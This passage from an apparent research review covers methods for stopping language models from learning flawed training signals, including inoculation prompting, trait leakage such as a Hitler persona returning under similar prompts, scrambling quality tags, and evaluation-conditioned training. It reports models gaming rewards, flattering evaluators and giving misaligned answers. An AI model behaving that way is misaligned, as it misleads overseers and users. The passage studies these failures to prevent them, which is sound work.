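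Inoculation also requires developers to know what they want to prevent. OpenAI could hardly have written an instruction about goblins before anyone had noticed them. In an experiment with crude measures of success, Azarbal and colleagues found that a general invitation to overfit worked better than naming the specific trick. Developers may therefore need only a vague suspicion of the problem, though this evidence comes from one kind of task.

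Developers who know the flaw could try to correct the reward instead. The researchers reply that some known flaws are hard to correct. For example, developers know that labellers can favour flattery, but have no obvious way to collect labels from people without this tendency.

In their inoculation experiments, Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that the method weakens with longer training. It also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

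### When the trait escapes its prompt

Inoculation relies on a trait staying tied to its training prompt, but the goblin references in OpenAI's models spread well beyond the Nerdy prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated traits can return under prompts that developers would not suspect.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. To inoculate the models against adopting his persona, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example. Models trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for their name in the format used for the 90 answers. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time when the prompt had no special instruction. But the rate was close to 100% when the prompt included the training instruction,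 and it was also substantial when the prompt told the model never to adopt an unexpected character. A different training instruction worked much better, and the persona returned only when the prompt was very similar to that instruction.

The words a prompt shares with the training instruction may matter more than the meaning of the whole instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unsafe behaviour to a new token and found that negating the training instruction often still triggered the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly restored a trait put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produced. Comparing internal states predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing text did, so developers could use this method to choose which prompts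 to test.

It also matters which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction present, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after learning from its own answers and 21.6% after learning from another model's. Learning from its own answers also removed the effect of instructions that were only similar to the training instruction or opposite to it. This may partly explain Anthropic's better results, but a second model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such improvement.

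Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (*Don't Inoculate Everything*, 2026) address the leak by adding examples of good behaviour under other prompts. They took the 5% of examples known to be free of the unwanted trait and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training examples. These clean examples came with varied prompts that did not ask for the trait, while the rest kept the inoculation prompt.

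This reduced leakage in all six of their tests, which included sycophancy and harmful advice, and on average it preserved more of the desired behaviour. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so varying the prompts accounted for some of the benefit. Average leakage was still higher than after training entirely on clean examples. It rose substantially when the researchers put bad examples into the clean set, so developers need a small set of examples they can trust.

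Even then, a user can bring back the trait by asking for it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the trait's plain-English name with a learned token that users can't easily type. In the main tests, when the prompt included the ordinary name, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned if the model had been trained with that name, and at most 8% if it had been trained with the token. When the prompt didn't name the trait, leakage was similar for both methods. On one of the three models, training with the token also weakened the desired behaviour.

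### Removing or scrambling visible metadata

If a model might come to rely on a quality score or reward tag, the simplest remedy is to delete that field before training. Christiano and colleagues similarly blacked out the Atari scores. Jia and Wu suggest removing unintended fields or making them worse predictors of the label, but they have not tested either remedy in a real training pipeline.

Their experiments support the second option. On science questions, a model trained with a tag that was right only half the time relied little on the tag and answered 91% of untagged questions correctly, compared with 86% after training with a tag that was always right. Preference labels are noisier than answers to science questions, so 50% accuracy in a choice between several options may not be a safe target for tags in preference training.

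Developers can completely remove the correlation in preference pairs. Suppose a quality score is higher for the preferred answer in 90% of 10,000 pairs. The developers add a copy of every pair with the two scores swapped and the label unchanged. The preferred answer now has the higher score in exactly half of the 20,000 pairs, so the score by itself no longer helps predict the label.

Neither remedy corrects labels that the score has already influenced. If labellers chose answers because they saw a green tick, deleting the tick from the training text doesn't remove its mistakes from the labels. The developers would also have to hide the tick from the labellers, who would then lose any useful information it gave them.

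Jia and Wu also propose checking the finished model by moving or removing each visible field while keeping the question the same. They recommend reporting accuracy without the field, accuracy when the field is misleading, and how often the model follows the field. They used this check throughout their experiments, so it is better tested than the remedies.

### Varying the conditions and recording them

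Developers can also vary the setting during training, for example by showing answers in several display formats or changing the length limit. The model should then be less likely to learn any one format or limit as part of the task. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used varied prompts in supervised fine-tuning, and their results are related evidence, but they do not show whether varying display formats or length limits would help in preference training.

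Varied training data also has to include examples of the right behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues re-examined models trained on requests for insecure code to use in teaching. The requests were worded in many different ways, but all of them led to insecure code. After this training, GPT-4.1 seemed well behaved under ordinary prompts, but it still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time under a prompt resembling the teaching requests. Likewise, varying the size of the context window won't stop a model from hurrying near the end unless some of the rewarded attempts show it working on to the end.

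Developers who can't vary the setting can at least record it, including the version of the labelling tool, the instructions, the time limit, the order of the answers and the company that employed the labeller. They could then compare how often bulleted answers win in different tools, as long as they had assigned pairs and labellers to the tools at random. Verhoeven and colleagues were able to link a weakness in their reward models to a second wave of recruitment because the dataset recorded when people had joined.

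In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) use such information during training. They add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt and then describe a better evaluator when people use the model. In one test, they trained a Llama model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, naming the slant in each prompt, and then asked the model for unbiased answers.

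The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without the descriptions and 49.4% after training with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore helped only when they were accurate. But the original model had scored 82.0% before it was trained on any slanted articles, so the descriptions prevented only about half of the decline.

A second test used reinforcement learning on simple addition problems. The reward for agreeing with the user varied, and each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers then described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to learn the distinction. The researchers could describe these evaluators exactly because they had invented them. A developer with real labels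 would have to know which features of the setting had influenced people's choices.
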